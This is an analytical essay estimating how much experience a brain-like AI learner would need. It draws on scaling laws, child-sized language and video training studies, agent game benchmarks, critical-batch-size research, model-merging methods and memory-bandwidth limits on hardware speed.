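An adult can pick up a game in two minutes because of what she learned as a child. A brain-like learner would have to acquire that knowledge during its own childhood, as people do. But that knowledge can't explain why her childhood took only twenty years. Any prior knowledge that made her childhood that short would have to come from evolution.

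Dwarkesh doubts that evolution could have supplied much knowledge directly, because a leading model's parameters fill terabytes, far more than the genome could hold. He thinks evolution more plausibly found good settings for learning and good goals to learn from. Knoche gives curiosity as an example of such a goal. Agent57, a game-playing program that earned rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations, was the first to beat the standard human score on all 57 games in an Atari collection. But it needed nearly 80 billion frames for its hardest game, or about 42 years of play, so curiosity alone doesn't make a learner efficient. According to Knoche, Byrnes also seems to doubt that reward functions explain much of the gap.

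People might also learn efficiently because they choose what to learn next. In theory this can save an enormous amount of data, but Gwern's essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* points out that children don't look like good experimenters. They press buttons more or less at random and watch the same video hundreds of times, and an adult who explored a new game more deliberately would learn it much faster. If children really are wasting much of their time, a machine that ran the same algorithm with better habits could reach an adult's level sooner. But researchers don't know what children learn from all that repetition.

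### What unlimited size would save

Larger networks learn more from each example, and the brain is larger than any LLM if one counts a synapse as a parameter. Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues fitted a formula for this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), usually known as the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced. They trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. The loss *L*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, followed

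$$L = c + \frac{A}{P^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where *P* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens and *c* is the loss that no model can avoid. They estimated *α* at 0.34 and *β* at 0.28. Because the formula adds the terms for size and data, unlimited size removes only the first of them, and a model with too little data would still predict badly.

The saving is easy to calculate for a model whose developers divided a fixed amount of computation as well as possible between size and data. Training takes computation proportional to *P* × *D*, and the best division makes *αA/P<sup>α</sup>* equal to *βB/D<sup>β</sup>*. The size term is then *β/α*, or 0.82, times the data term. If *P* becomes infinite, the size term vanishes, so the data term can grow to 1.82 times its old value without making the loss any worse. The amount of data can therefore shrink by a factor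 of

$$\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta} = 1.82^{1/0.28} \approx 8.5$$

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) found errors in the original fit, and its corrected exponents give 7.1, so Dwarkesh's figure of "~10" is about right.

Developers often train small models on far more text than the formula recommends, though, because small models are cheaper to run. The eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the original formula, an infinitely large model could match it with about 55 times less text, and by the corrected formula, about 170 times less. Even then, it would need at least 90 billion tokens, or about 450 times what a person hears and reads. On this calculation, size explains one or two of the roughly five orders of magnitude between the amounts of language that people and LLMs learn from.

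The formula describes training in which the model sees each piece of text about once. Developers have other options when text is scarce and computation is plentiful. Repeating the same text up to four times works almost as well as adding new text, according to earlier research that *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) used 200 million tokens, which is also Dwarkesh's figure for a human upbringing. They made many passes over the text, used larger models, and averaged the predictions of several of them. To stop the models from just memorising the text, they used 30 times the usual weight decay, which continually pulls the parameters towards zero. They estimate that this recipe, taken to its limit, would match the standard method with 5.17 times less data.

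*q0* (2026) reports a larger improvement from training a population of models that learn from one another over hundreds of passes through a fixed text. This method matched the baseline's prediction loss with 12.9 times less data. This is good evidence that the Chinchilla formula doesn't set a firm limit on sample efficiency, but the improvement is still tiny compared with a 100,000-fold gap.

Knoche's argument about size is a problem for the shortest forecasts. If people need so little data partly because their brains are large, a brain-like learner on much smaller hardware would need more than twenty years' worth of experience.

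### Two hours of Atari, and the practice nobody sees

Brains also seem to use model-based reinforcement learning, which is learning from reward with the help of a world model. A world model is learned, and it predicts what will happen next, including the effects of actions. It can be used to plan or to practise on imagined events. Knoche considers model-based reinforcement learning the main algorithmic ingredient missing from today's LLMs. Developers reward LLMs for good answers late in training, but LLMs have no separate world model to practise in.

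The game-playing program EfficientZero V2, which Shengjie Wang, Shaohuai Liu and colleagues published in 2024, shows how much a world model can reduce the experience a program needs. It starts from random weights. Before each move, it samples a few possible actions and uses its world model to look ahead, concentrating on the most promising ones. It also goes back over stored games with its latest model, so it can learn something new from them.

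The program took 100,000 actions in each of 26 Atari games, or about two hours of play. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1, its median was 1.29 and its mean 2.43. It beat the tester in 15 games, sometimes by a wide margin (62,000 points to 8,500 in *Asterix*). But in *Private Eye*, where rewards are rare and the player has to search a large map, it scored about 100 and the human about 70,000. The tester had practised for roughly two hours too, but he also had a lifetime of experience to draw on. So for fast arcade games, machines that start from scratch already need no more outside experience than people do.

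Byrnes objects to counting only outside experience. If later work showed that AlphaZero needed only 100 of its roughly 40 million games to learn the rules and could have simulated the rest, Byrnes would find that interesting but would "still care about the 40,000,000 number". People also practise in their heads, but their 100,000 waking hours already include that time. A commenter suggested that people might run mental simulations unconsciously and far faster than real time, but Byrnes didn't find that plausible.

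A fair comparison of algorithms has to count imagined practice and repetition. Hundreds of passes through 100 million tokens add up to tens of billions, and no child reads her books that often. But imagined practice need not take as long as practice in the world. It doesn't require an oven, a road or a teacher, so only the machine's hardware limits its speed. Even if a brain-like learner needs as much practice in total as a person, it might need the outside world for only part of it.

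### A child's share of the data

Researchers have also tried training networks on roughly as much language as a child gets. The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition, limits language models to 100 million words of training text. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes a round in which entrants could go through that text at most ten times. The organisers' own corpus includes speech to children, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles.

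These models learn grammar surprisingly well. The main test uses pairs of sentences that differ in one detail and measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one. A few entries in the 2025 round came close to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, trained on far more text. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the winners of the first round outscored Llama 2 on that round's tests. An entry for the 2026 challenge, *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), chose the right sentence 78% of the time, and *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) gives 80.75% as the best English score in the challenge's multilingual track by early May.

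Models trained on a child's share of text learn much less about the world. The model that scored 78% got 55% on a test of everyday knowledge, where guessing gives 50%, and 22% on a test of tracking the contents of a set of boxes, where guessing gives 20%. A five-year-old would do better on the boxes test. Charpentier and colleagues also found that standard networks trained on so little data don't reliably learn from examples in a prompt, an ability that lets large models pick up new tasks quickly. They cite earlier work in which the circuits behind this ability formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 25 times the competition's limit.

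Copying a child's circumstances hasn't helped much. Many entrants use a curriculum that starts with easy text, but changes to the network's design or training objective have worked better. In the 2025 round, nobody in the main 100-million-word track beat the previous year's winning method. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) reports a gain of 11 points over the multilingual baseline, partly from having an LLM summarise and translate the training text. It also notes that other entrants had found that some child-like text, such as speech to children, lowered benchmark scores. The Qwenfant model was trained on little text, but the LLM that prepared that text had been trained on a great deal, so the result doesn't show that a child's data is enough.

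Text alone may be the wrong test, since children hear words while looking at things. Researchers can train networks on something closer to what children see by using recordings from cameras on infants' heads. These networks can learn which words go with which objects, although *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) notes doubts about how robust and general this learning is.

Results for basic vision have been much better. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network on 868 hours of such video, about three months of waking life. The network receives one frame and a tenth of another, taken less than half a second later, and has to fill in the rest. To do this well, it has to use the first frame to work out what things look like and the few visible patches of the second to work out how they moved.

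The researchers then probe the trained network by changing its input slightly. If they shift one patch of a cup, the network predicts that the rest of the cup will move with it and the table will not, which shows where the cup ends. Without any labelled examples, the network was over 90% accurate at judging which of two points was farther away. It was nearly perfect on most of a set of tests about what happens when a hand pushes, lifts or pulls away an object.

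The network did nearly as well on most tasks with 132 hours from one child, or about two weeks of waking life. That held even when it went through the child's videos once, in chronological order, with clips shuffled only within spans of a day or less. Byrnes's objection about endless repetition is therefore weak here.

The choice of algorithm made a large difference. V-JEPA 2, another video model, did well on the physical tests after its usual training but not after training on the children's videos. Aw and colleagues' network did much worse when they hid equal parts of both frames instead of most of the second. These results support Byrnes's general view that a better algorithm can replace a lot of data. But the researchers also designed the procedures for getting answers from the network, and they compare these procedures to circuits that evolution might have built in. The network has no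 words, can't plan and has no object permanence (the understanding that a hidden object still exists), which infants develop in their first year. Two weeks of video is enough to learn some of a baby's visual abilities, but nobody has shown a similar result for a ten-year-old's thinking.

### People and machines learn the same new games

The fairest test of quick learning gives people and machines a task that is new to both. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 text games with hidden and often counterintuitive rules for *Learn2Play Bench*. In one game, working hard does nothing for the player's career, but stealing a colleague's lunch earns a promotion. LLM agents and college students played each game five times, or ten if it was hard, and could use what they learned from earlier attempts. The agents' weights stayed fixed, so they had to learn from records of their own play.

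Between 21 and 30 students played each game, and the researchers ranked them by their best attempt. The table compares the top students in each game with several agents. OpenCode and Claude Code are programs that let a model take actions and keep notes.

| Player | Best attempt | Average attempt | Improvement per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 7.3 |
| Top five students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 4.6 |
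| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | 1.8 |

The best agents now learn these games from a handful of attempts at least as well as a typical student. The top five students averaged 75.1, so the average student must have scored lower, and the three strongest agents in the table all scored above 75.1. Li and colleagues emphasise that the top humans reached higher peak scores than any agent, but the top human in each game was the best of more than twenty people, chosen by that same score.

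People still learn differently from agents. They varied their strategy more, and they followed a bad attempt with a new personal best 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. After a few failures, one agent concluded that more valuable gems were impossible to make and kept repeating the recipes it knew. Several models also improved more slowly when the characters or layout changed between attempts, even though the rule stayed the same. But agents were better at long sequences of actions and exact calculation, and some students seem to have lost interest in testing their ideas.

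These results weaken one of Dwarkesh's arguments. He says prior knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because even a trained LLM needs material from hundreds of experts to acquire another professional skill, while an educated person can learn a programming language without a hundred professors. In *Learn2Play Bench*, trained LLMs needed only five or ten attempts. But Dwarkesh means skills that developers build into a model's weights, while these agents relied on notes that someone could delete. A brain-like learner would have to turn such quick lessons into lasting knowledge and build on them for years, which short games don't test. The agents also began with trillions of tokens of training, so their quick learning doesn't show how much experience a learner needs to reach that starting point.

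### Two years or two hundred?

A natural first guess is that a machine running the brain's algorithm, with similar capacity and drives, would need twenty years of experience to match an adult. That much is enough for people, and the millionfold figure comes from systems that learn differently. The actual requirement could be several times higher or lower.

A brain-like algorithm could need less experience than a human because childhood is not an efficient way to learn. A machine wouldn't have to wait for a body to grow, and it could explore more sensibly than a toddler. With extra computation, current language models can get five to thirteen times as much out of a fixed amount of text, and a similar gain would cut twenty years of experience to between two and four. That estimate is optimistic because the brain may already use the same methods, since it is very large and replays old experience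 at night.

A brain-like algorithm could need more experience than a human if engineers missed something that evolution supplied. In Dubey's game, hiding familiar cues made people about ten times slower, and a learner slowed as much throughout its childhood would need two hundred years of experience. One game is weak evidence about a whole childhood, and the slowdown might be much worse. For example, a learner with no interest in speech might never learn to talk. Most early designs probably won't work, and for one that does, two to two hundred years is a rough guess.

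## Can many copies learn at once and pool what they learned?

The owners of a brain-like AI could divide whatever experience it needs among many copies if they could pool the results, meaning combine what the copies learned separately into one model. Byrnes asked whether this is possible in 2021, in the comments under his post *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, and he calls it the parallel-experiences question. He imagines ten identical copies of a model that resembles an eight-year-old's brain. For the next hour, one copy reads a book about trucks, another watches a television show about baking, a third builds a sandcastle in virtual reality, and the rest do other things. The question is whether engineers could then produce one model that has learned all ten lessons and is no worse than if it had gone through them one after another.

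### What animals never had the chance to do

Byrnes guessed that a machine learning engineer would answer "Yeah duh", because the field has always trained models this way. He thought a biologist would call the idea science fiction, because brains didn't evolve to do it. His post adopted the biologist's answer as a worst case. After a commenter objected, he added a note that training might be faster.

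The commenter pointed out that AlphaZero learned in a few hours because hundreds or thousands of copies played at once, each at an ordinary speed. The commenter argued that the biologist's answer assumes what it needs to prove. Animals can't split in two, merge again or store exact recordings of what happened to them, so they couldn't pool what they learned even if their learning algorithm allowed it. The absence of pooling in nature is therefore no evidence either way. The commenter also found it hard to see how extra information could hurt, since someone facing a deadly maze would be glad to watch as many other people as possible run through it first.

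Byrnes agreed that parallel copies would help, but he didn't know whether they could cut thirty years of serial experience to fifteen, five or two. Some lessons have to come in order. People learn multiplication before exponentiation, and both long before "nonabelian cohomology", a topic in advanced mathematics. He was "cautiously optimistic" that copies could share part of an upbringing if their activities were different enough and they merged and separated often enough. In *Two subsystems*, he expects scaling up, debugging, parallelising and training to add "only a couple years" altogether once someone has the algorithm. That would be optimistic if most of an upbringing had to be serial and the hardware ran no faster than a brain.

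The commenter is right about animals, but by the same argument, a faithful copy of the brain's algorithm might merge badly, because evolution never selected brains for learning that merges well. Another commenter noted that the brain seems to learn very quickly from one experience at a time, and that nobody knows how. An algorithm that learns so much from a single stream of experience may gain less from a thousand streams.

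People pool what they learn by talking. Byrnes mentions a group project in which members study different topics and then teach one another, but he doesn't expect this to speed up an immature AI much, because it already has textbooks. Talking is also extremely slow. At the ten bits per second that Zheng and Meister estimate for human behaviour, a person would need two and a half million years to dictate an eight-bit number for each of her hundred trillion synapses. Copies of a computer model can send such numbers directly to one another.

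### The longest chain of lessons

Suppose every lesson in an upbringing has a list of other lessons that must come before it. The serial part *S* is then the longest chain of lessons in which each depends on the last, and extra copies can shorten everything except that chain. Ronald Graham, a mathematician who studied scheduling in the 1960s, proved a useful limit for problems of this kind. If no copy sits idle while there is a lesson it could take, *N* copies at ordinary speed finish in a time *T* that obeys

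$$T \le S + \frac{E - S}{N}$$

where *E* is the total experience. With twenty years of total experience and a two-year chain, ten copies need at most 3.8 years and a hundred copies at most 2.2. After that, more copies hardly help. Like the earlier formula, this one assumes that pooling is instant and perfect.

The longest sequence of things a person must learn in order while growing up may be surprisingly short. Mathematics is the school subject that most obviously has to be learned in order. A pupil who has an hour of it on 180 days a year for thirteen years spends 2,340 hours in class, which is about 2.3% of her 102,000 waking hours by age twenty. A learner that did nothing else for sixteen hours a day would finish those lessons in about five months, or perhaps ten with homework.

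This calculation only counts timetabled hours, so it probably understates how much learning has to happen in order. A pupil has to be able to read and follow an explanation before she can learn algebra, and she may need the days between lessons to absorb them. Order also seems to matter much more in the early years than at school, judging by the lasting difficulties of deaf adults who had little language as small children. If the first five years had to happen in order and the rest of childhood added only one more year of learning that did, *S* would be about six years out of twenty. Nobody has measured *S*, and one could argue for half or twice that figure.

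Even in infancy, though, ten copies could each look at a different room and combine what they learned about objects. They would be learning the same things from different examples. Whether that saves time depends on how much each new example adds, and machine learning has a formula for this.

### When a thousand examples are as good as a million

A neural network learns through a series of small updates to its weights. Each training example gives a gradient, which is a direction in which to change the weights, and the network usually averages the gradients from a batch of examples to make one update. Different machines can process the examples in a batch at the same time, but the updates must happen in order, because each starts from the weights the last one produced. A batch of 1,000 is therefore like 1,000 identical copies that each have one experience and then merge.

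McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out when a bigger batch stops being worthwhile. A single example's gradient is mostly noise, and averaging over *B* examples divides the variance of that noise by *B*. Once the noise is small compared with the signal, a second batch just gives nearly the same answer again. In their model, the best improvement that one update can make is

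$$\Delta L = \frac{\Delta L_{\max}}{1 + B_{\text{noise}}/B}$$

where the noise scale, $B_{\text{noise}}$, is roughly the variance of the individual gradients divided by the squared length of their average. A batch as large as the noise scale makes half the progress per update that an infinite batch would.

Over a whole training run, this leads to a trade-off between time and data:

$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\min}} - 1\right)\left(\frac{E}{E_{\min}} - 1\right) = 1$$

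Here *S* counts sequential updates and *E* counts examples, rather than years. $S_{\min}$ is the smallest number of updates that can reach a given level of skill, however large the batch, and $E_{\min}$ is the smallest number of examples that can do so, however many updates it takes. The critical batch size is $E_{\min}/S_{\min}$. Beyond that size, adding more examples to the batch barely reduces the number of sequential updates needed. At exactly that size, training takes twice the minimum of both. Since *E* equals *B* times *S*, the equation simplifies to

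$$S = S_{\min} + \frac{E_{\min}}{B}$$

which has the same form as Graham's limit, with a fixed serial part and another part that the copies can share.

Suppose a brain-like learner needs at least a billion examples, each one second of experience. That is about 32 years, close to the 30 years that the researcher Ajeya Cotra allowed for growing up in the forecast Byrnes was discussing. Suppose also that the critical batch size is 1,000 and that every copy runs at ordinary human speed.

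| Copies, pooling every second | Sequential updates | Wall-clock time | Total experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 billion | 32 years | 32 years |
| 100 | 11 million | 127 days | 35 years |
| 1,000 | 2 million | 23 days | 63 years |
| 10,000 | 1.1 million | 13 days | 350 years |
| No limit | 1 million | 12 days | No limit |

The first hundred copies save more than 31 years and require very little extra experience. Going from a thousand copies to ten thousand saves only ten days and requires over five times as much total experience.

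The figure of 1,000 is made up, and the result depends heavily on it. McCandlish and colleagues measured critical batch sizes from 20 to more than 10 million in different tasks. If the critical batch size were 20, the same learner with 20 copies would need just over three years. If it were 10 million, the learner with 10 million copies would finish in three minutes and twenty seconds, which is not believable.

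The example gives an absurd three-minute childhood because it assumes that one second is long enough for a lesson. Many things a child does take much longer to succeed or fail. If the learner still needed two million updates but each had to wait for ten minutes of experience, a thousand copies would take 38 years. Longer lessons might teach more, so fewer updates might be enough, but we can't work that out from the formula.

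The example also assumes that the copies pool what they learned every second and that the brain's learning rule produces something like a gradient that engineers can average. Neuroscientists don't know whether it does. The mathematics also assumes that examples come at random from the same source throughout training, but a child's experiences don't come that way.

LLMs evidently don't need their lessons in order, which complicates Byrnes's point about multiplication. Developers shuffle the training text, so a page about cohomology can land in the same batch as a page about counting, and the models still learn both subjects. But a network that can't yet count probably learns little from the cohomology page beyond some vocabulary, so shuffling wastes part of the text. Developers can tolerate this waste because they have trillions of tokens. A learner with only twenty years of experience would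 have to waste much less.

### Measurements on real networks

McCandlish and colleagues found the smallest critical batch in a network that compresses pictures of house numbers. They found the largest in OpenAI's system for playing the video game Dota 2 in teams of five, though that figure is a lower bound. They expected harder tasks to have larger critical batches because the examples have less in common, and they expected the same of tasks with rare rewards. Growing up is a hard task with rare rewards, so a brain-like learner that followed this pattern could use a great many copies. OpenAI said that its Dota system played the equivalent of 45,000 years in ten months, which required running a huge number of games at once.

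The commenter who argued with Byrnes gave an example from image recognition. Jonas Geiping and colleagues (2021) trained a network on its entire dataset at every update. The network needed 3,000 updates, compared with 117,000 when trained on ordinary small batches. With unlimited hardware, training this way would be 39 times faster in wall-clock time.

Extra copies seem to help least at the start of training. McCandlish and colleagues found that the critical batch typically grows at least tenfold during training, because the gradient shrinks as the network improves while the noise stays about the same. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, also saw it grow in language models with one billion and seven billion parameters. They took versions saved at different points in training, trained each for another two billion tokens at several batch sizes, and noted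 the batch size at which the loss began to get worse. Model size made little difference to the critical batch, which was near zero at first, rose quickly, then levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens.

They applied this by starting with a small batch and doubling it twice during training. The smaller model reached a slightly better loss than the original with 43% fewer sequential updates. The equivalent for a brain-like learner would be to raise one infant, or a handful, and add copies as they matured. This fits what human development suggests about the early years, although a language model's "infancy" is measured in updates, and there is no obvious way to convert those to human time.

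In 2018, McCandlish and colleagues hoped to predict the critical batch from the noise scale, which is easy to measure, but Merrill and colleagues found that the noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude. The 2018 derivation assumes a simpler update rule than those used to train language models, and it assumes that the loss is equally sensitive to weight changes in every direction. Engineers building a brain-like learner might therefore have to find its critical batch by trial and error.

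The trade-off formula also implies that a batch of one always makes the best use of data. But Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, notes that with the usual update rule for language models, the best batch for a fixed amount of text is much larger than one and grows with the amount of text. Schaipp proposes a different law, with separate terms for model size, batch size and the number of updates. When the law is fitted to 246 language model training results, the best batch size grows as the 0.566 power of the amount of data, regardless of model size, so the number of updates grows only as the 0.434 power. The law is also flawed, because when fitted to this data it implies that a big enough model could predict language perfectly.

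Critical batches grow in much the same way. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a law from earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, in which the critical batch is 22.91 × *D*<sup>0.47</sup> tokens for a total of *D* tokens. At that batch size, a billion tokens take about 2,600 sequential updates and a hundred billion take about 29,500, so a hundred times more data requires only about eleven times as many updates. If a brain-like learner scaled similarly and needed two hundred years of experience instead of twenty, the number of sequential updates would grow by a factor of 3.4 rather than ten.

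A single model can also have different critical batches for different skills. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) concerns models trained on records of what users do. The critical batch was about 570 examples for overall prediction, but about a third of that for measures that reward putting the right item near the top of a list. So a thousand copies might speed up the learning of some skills much more than others.

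Large batches may call for a different learning rule. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, compared five update rules for language models, tuning each separately at every batch size. A rule called SOAP was best with batches of 128,000 to a million tokens, but at two million it fell to third, behind Shampoo and one other rule. The brain's rule evolved in animals that each learn from one experience at a time. Engineers who wanted to pool what a thousand copies learned might have to change that rule, and the changed rule might lose some of the brain's sample efficiency.

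Dang and colleagues also found that much of the damage from large batches is concentrated in a few directions. When they made the batch sixteen times larger partway through training, the loss got worse. They then kept small-batch updates in the 768 most sensitive directions, out of about 85 million, and used the large batch for the rest. This removed between 35% and 59.5% of the damage over the next stretch of training, whereas using 768 random directions made at most a 3% difference. A brain-like learner might similarly be able to share most of its learning among copies and keep only a small part serial, though this experiment followed the models for only a short time after the change.

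### Methods of pooling, and where they fail

The standard method is to average the copies' gradients at every update. If all the copies start each update with the same weights, the result is exactly what one machine would get from all their data in one batch. But each copy has to send its gradients each time. For a model with a hundred trillion weights, one for each synapse in the brain, that is 100 terabytes at one byte per weight, which takes over two hours to send on a 100-gigabit-per-second link. If the model were spread over a thousand chips with a link each, it would still take eight seconds, so pooling every second would need better hardware or a way to send less data.

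Copies can also communicate less often. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained eight copies of a language model separately for 500 updates at a time. They then averaged the total change in each copy's weights and used the result to make one large update to a shared model, from which all eight copies started again. This worked as well as averaging after every update, with 500 times less communication, and it still worked when each copy trained on a different kind of text. It is the closest current practice to Byrnes's idea of merging and separating frequently.

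However, DiLoCo did slightly worse than a single copy that went through the same total amount of text in sequence, though that copy made eight times as many updates and took eight times as long. The main experiments also started with a partly trained model, which matters because copies merge more easily once they share some training.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020), Jonathan Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of an image classifier on the same data in different orders. If the copies separated at the start of training, averaging their weights usually gave a useless network. If they separated after a short period of shared training, the average worked about as well as either copy. Networks that develop independently can use different units for the same job, so averaging them mixes unrelated weights. Byrnes's ten eight-year-olds start out identical,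 so they are the favourable case for averaging, but it would be hopeless for two brain-like learners raised separately from birth.

Engineers also merge models once, after training ends. *Model Soups* (Wortsman et al., 2022) averaged the weights of several versions of an image model that had been trained further on the same task in different ways, and the average was often more accurate than the best single version. Merging models trained on different tasks is harder. If only one of ten copies has learned to bake, a plain average keeps only a tenth of the change in its weights. Adding up the ten copies' changes avoids this, but changes that push the same weight in opposite directions cancel out. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav et al., 2023) reduces the problem by discarding small changes and settling conflicts over direction by a kind of majority vote. The merged models are still usually worse than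 one model trained on all the tasks together.

The US defence research agency DARPA funded a programme called Shared-Experience Lifelong Learning. One of its results, *Lightweight Learner for Shared Knowledge Lifelong Learning* (2023) by Yunhao Ge, Laurent Itti and colleagues, used 102 image-recognition tasks, such as telling apart kinds of flower or vehicle. The agents all had the same large network, which never changed, and each trained a small add-on for its own task. They then exchanged the add-ons, along with summaries that helped the others recognise when to use them. Every agent could then do all 102 tasks, and sharing the work cut the learning time almost in proportion to the number of agents.

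The learning divided so well among the agents because their lessons never interacted. The shared network stayed fixed, so what one agent learned about trucks couldn't help any agent learn about buses. A child's lessons, by contrast, gradually change how she understands everything else. A brain-like learner could use add-ons for specialised adult knowledge, but its early learning would have to change the shared network, where pooling is hardest.

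Robot fleets usually pool recordings rather than weights. In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping* (2016), Sergey Levine and colleagues at Google used six to fourteen robot arms at a time to make over 800,000 attempts to pick up objects in two months. A single network learned from all the attempts, and improved versions of it then controlled the arms. The robots can also be different models. The *Open X-Embodiment* project (2023) combined recordings from 22 kinds of robot, and a network trained on the mixture generally did better than networks trained on one laboratory's data. These are narrow skills, but the results show that experience from many bodies can improve one controller.

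Sharing recordings avoids the problem of mismatched weights, but a copy still has to learn from them. A brain-like learner might treat other copies' recordings as memories and replay them alongside its own. If replay ran at ten times real speed for eight hours a night, the learner could cover 80 hours of experience, or the sixteen-hour days of five copies. To learn from more copies, it would have to replay faster, choose the most useful moments, or replay several memories at once. It may also learn less from watching another copy's attempt than from making its own, because it doesn't see what would have happened if it had followed its own plan.

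### Six short attempts or one long one

Copies that never exchange anything are much less useful. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, tests how AI agents improve during long tasks in fields such as software, science and mathematics. In one experiment, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks. In one arrangement, it worked continuously and kept its files and the feedback on earlier attempts. In the other, it made six separate two-hour attempts, and the researchers erased everything between attempts and counted only the best result. The continuous run averaged 43.0, and the best of the six attempts averaged 36.1.

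A separate run by an agent using GPT-5.5 shows how later work can build on earlier work. The agent had to reproduce the analysis of the first gravitational wave ever detected. It submitted 224 attempts in twelve hours, and only 27 raised its best score by at least a tenth of a percentage point. It first built a crude analysis that the judge could score. Later, the feedback showed that its main weakness was its estimate of how the two colliding objects moved, and it raised that part of the score from 64 to 89 in about an hour. It then left that part alone and fixed the remaining errors. An agent starting afresh every two hours would have had to rediscover the weakness each time.

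This result isn't evidence against parallel learning in general, because the six attempts had no way to share what they found. The experiment didn't test the arrangement Byrnes asked about, in which six copies would work for a while, combine what they had learned and then carry on. Separate attempts may also be preferable when time is short, since all six could run at once and finish in two hours. These agents, like those in *Learn2Play Bench*, learned only by keeping files and notes, so the result bears only indirectly on a brain-like learner.

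### Learning every job at once

Some of the largest claims for pooling are about AI that can already do a job. In a 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Dwarkesh argued that once AI systems can learn on the job as people do, companies will deploy copies throughout the economy and combine what they learn. One model would in effect be learning every job in the world, and it might quickly become superintelligent even with no further improvement to its algorithm. He doesn't think current systems can learn this way, because they don't retain what they pick up while working.

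Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, discussed a similar idea with Dwarkesh that November. Sutskever described releasing a system that resembles a brilliant, eager fifteen-year-old who knows very little and has to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Dwarkesh suggested that copies of the system could learn all these jobs at once and merge what they learned, which people can't do. Sutskever thought rapid economic growth was likely to follow.

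Pooling works well for copies that learn different jobs. By the time they start work, they share the common foundation that makes merging easier, and a copy learning plumbing doesn't have to wait for another to learn law. Companies already do something like this on a small scale. In 2025, the software company Cursor described how it updates the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. It records which suggestions users accept, trains the model on those records, and releases a new version, and each round takes about two hours. But the model only learns to make better suggestions, from feedback that arrives within seconds. Nobody has yet merged the lasting expertise of thousands of AI accountants and engineers.

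Neither Dwarkesh nor Sutskever offered evidence that such a merger would work, and owners might not allow it, because a copy that had spent a year inside a company would have learned its secrets. Many jobs also give feedback slowly. If a lawsuit takes a year, a million copies handling a million lawsuits at once would still wait a year for the first verdict.

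## How much faster than a brain could the learner run?

Extra copies can't shorten the part of an upbringing that has to happen in order, so the only way to finish that part sooner is to run a single copy faster, at a higher speed-up factor. Nobody can measure this factor for a brain-like learner, so people estimate it by calculation and compare the results with the speeds of LLMs and brain simulations.

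Chips look much faster than brains if one compares only their smallest parts. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and hardware on LessWrong, makes this comparison in his essay *Brain Efficiency*. A neuron fires at most about a thousand times a second, and its signals travel at up to 100 metres per second. A chip's clock ticks about a billion times a second, and its signals travel at roughly half the speed of light. Chips are about a million times faster by both measures, though Byrnes puts the difference nearer ten million. At a million times the brain's speed, twenty years of learning would take ten and a half minutes.

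Neither of them expects that. The brain's hundred trillion or so synapses all work at once, and each both stores information and computes with it. A computer keeps a model's contents in memory and has to move them to its arithmetic units whenever it uses them, which usually takes far longer than the arithmetic.

### Thirty passes a second

Suppose a model takes up one terabyte and the hardware can read 30 terabytes per second from memory. If every step of thought requires reading the whole model, the learner can take at most 30 steps per second, however fast the chips calculate.

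LLMs have the same limit, because they normally read all their weights to produce each token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that a phone that reads 77 gigabytes per second can produce at most 19 tokens a second with an eight-billion-parameter model at four bits per weight. Current phones reach about that speed. Faster chips often fall well short of their limit. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's L4 chip reached 81% of its peak reading speed when it ran one stream of text, but the much faster H100 reached only 27%. Most of the H100's shortfall came from waiting for another processor to launch each small piece of work, so better software might recover some of the lost speed.

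Whether 30 passes a second is fast depends on how many passes make up a subjective second. Cannell notes that people recognise a complicated scene in 100 milliseconds to a second, and that each step of processing in the brain takes about ten milliseconds. If the learner needed a full pass for each step, it would need 100 passes per subjective second and would run on this hardware at less than a third of human speed. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) guesses very loosely that a thought takes 0.3 seconds. If one pass produced a whole thought, the learner would run at nine times human speed. The calculations below use the more cautious figure of 100 passes per subjective second.

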